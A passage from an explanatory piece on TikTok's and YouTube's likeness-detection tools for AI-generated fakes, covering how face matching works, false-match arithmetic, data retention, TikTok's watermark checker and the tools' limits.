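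Likeness detection finds fakes after someone publishes them. YouTube offers it to all adult creators, while TikTok limits it to eligible creators and public figures. After Jumio verifies a creator's identity, TikTok computes a representation of the face and scans AI-generated content for matches. The creator reviews the results and reports any unauthorised use, according to Biometric Update.

The tool can't distinguish authorised from unauthorised videos, because the same face may appear in a fake and in something the creator made on purpose. Asking the creator to review each match solves this, but it can create a lot of work. TikTok says it has labelled more than 5 billion AI-generated videos. If each contained one face, a false match rate of one in a million would give every enrolled person about 5,000 false matches, and a rate of one in a billion would give about five. A threshold strict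 enough to keep the list of matches short will miss more fakes.

TikTok says it uses the face representation only to look for the person's likeness in AI-generated content, and that it deletes this and related data within 30 days after the person turns the tool off or closes the account. Under its contract with TikTok, Jumio may use the information only for verification. Turning the tool off or closing the account also ends the protection, so a creator who wants to stay protected has to let TikTok keep the face representation indefinitely.

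Alongside likeness detection, TikTok launched a tool that checks whether its own AI features made or edited an image or video. Anyone can use it without an account. It looks for attached information about the file's origin and for TikTok's invisible watermark, so it may help Ruth show that a picture is fake if someone made it on TikTok. It isn't designed to recognise fakes made with other companies' tools.

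Likeness detection doesn't stop anyone from making an edit, and Ruth's colleagues may see a video before detection finds it. It also doesn't cover a humiliating still that a classmate sends to a private group chat. But detection doesn't depend on how someone made the fake. If a seller uses an open model to put a creator in a video and uploads it to YouTube, a photo editor's own-face rule doesn't apply, but likeness detection might still find the video.
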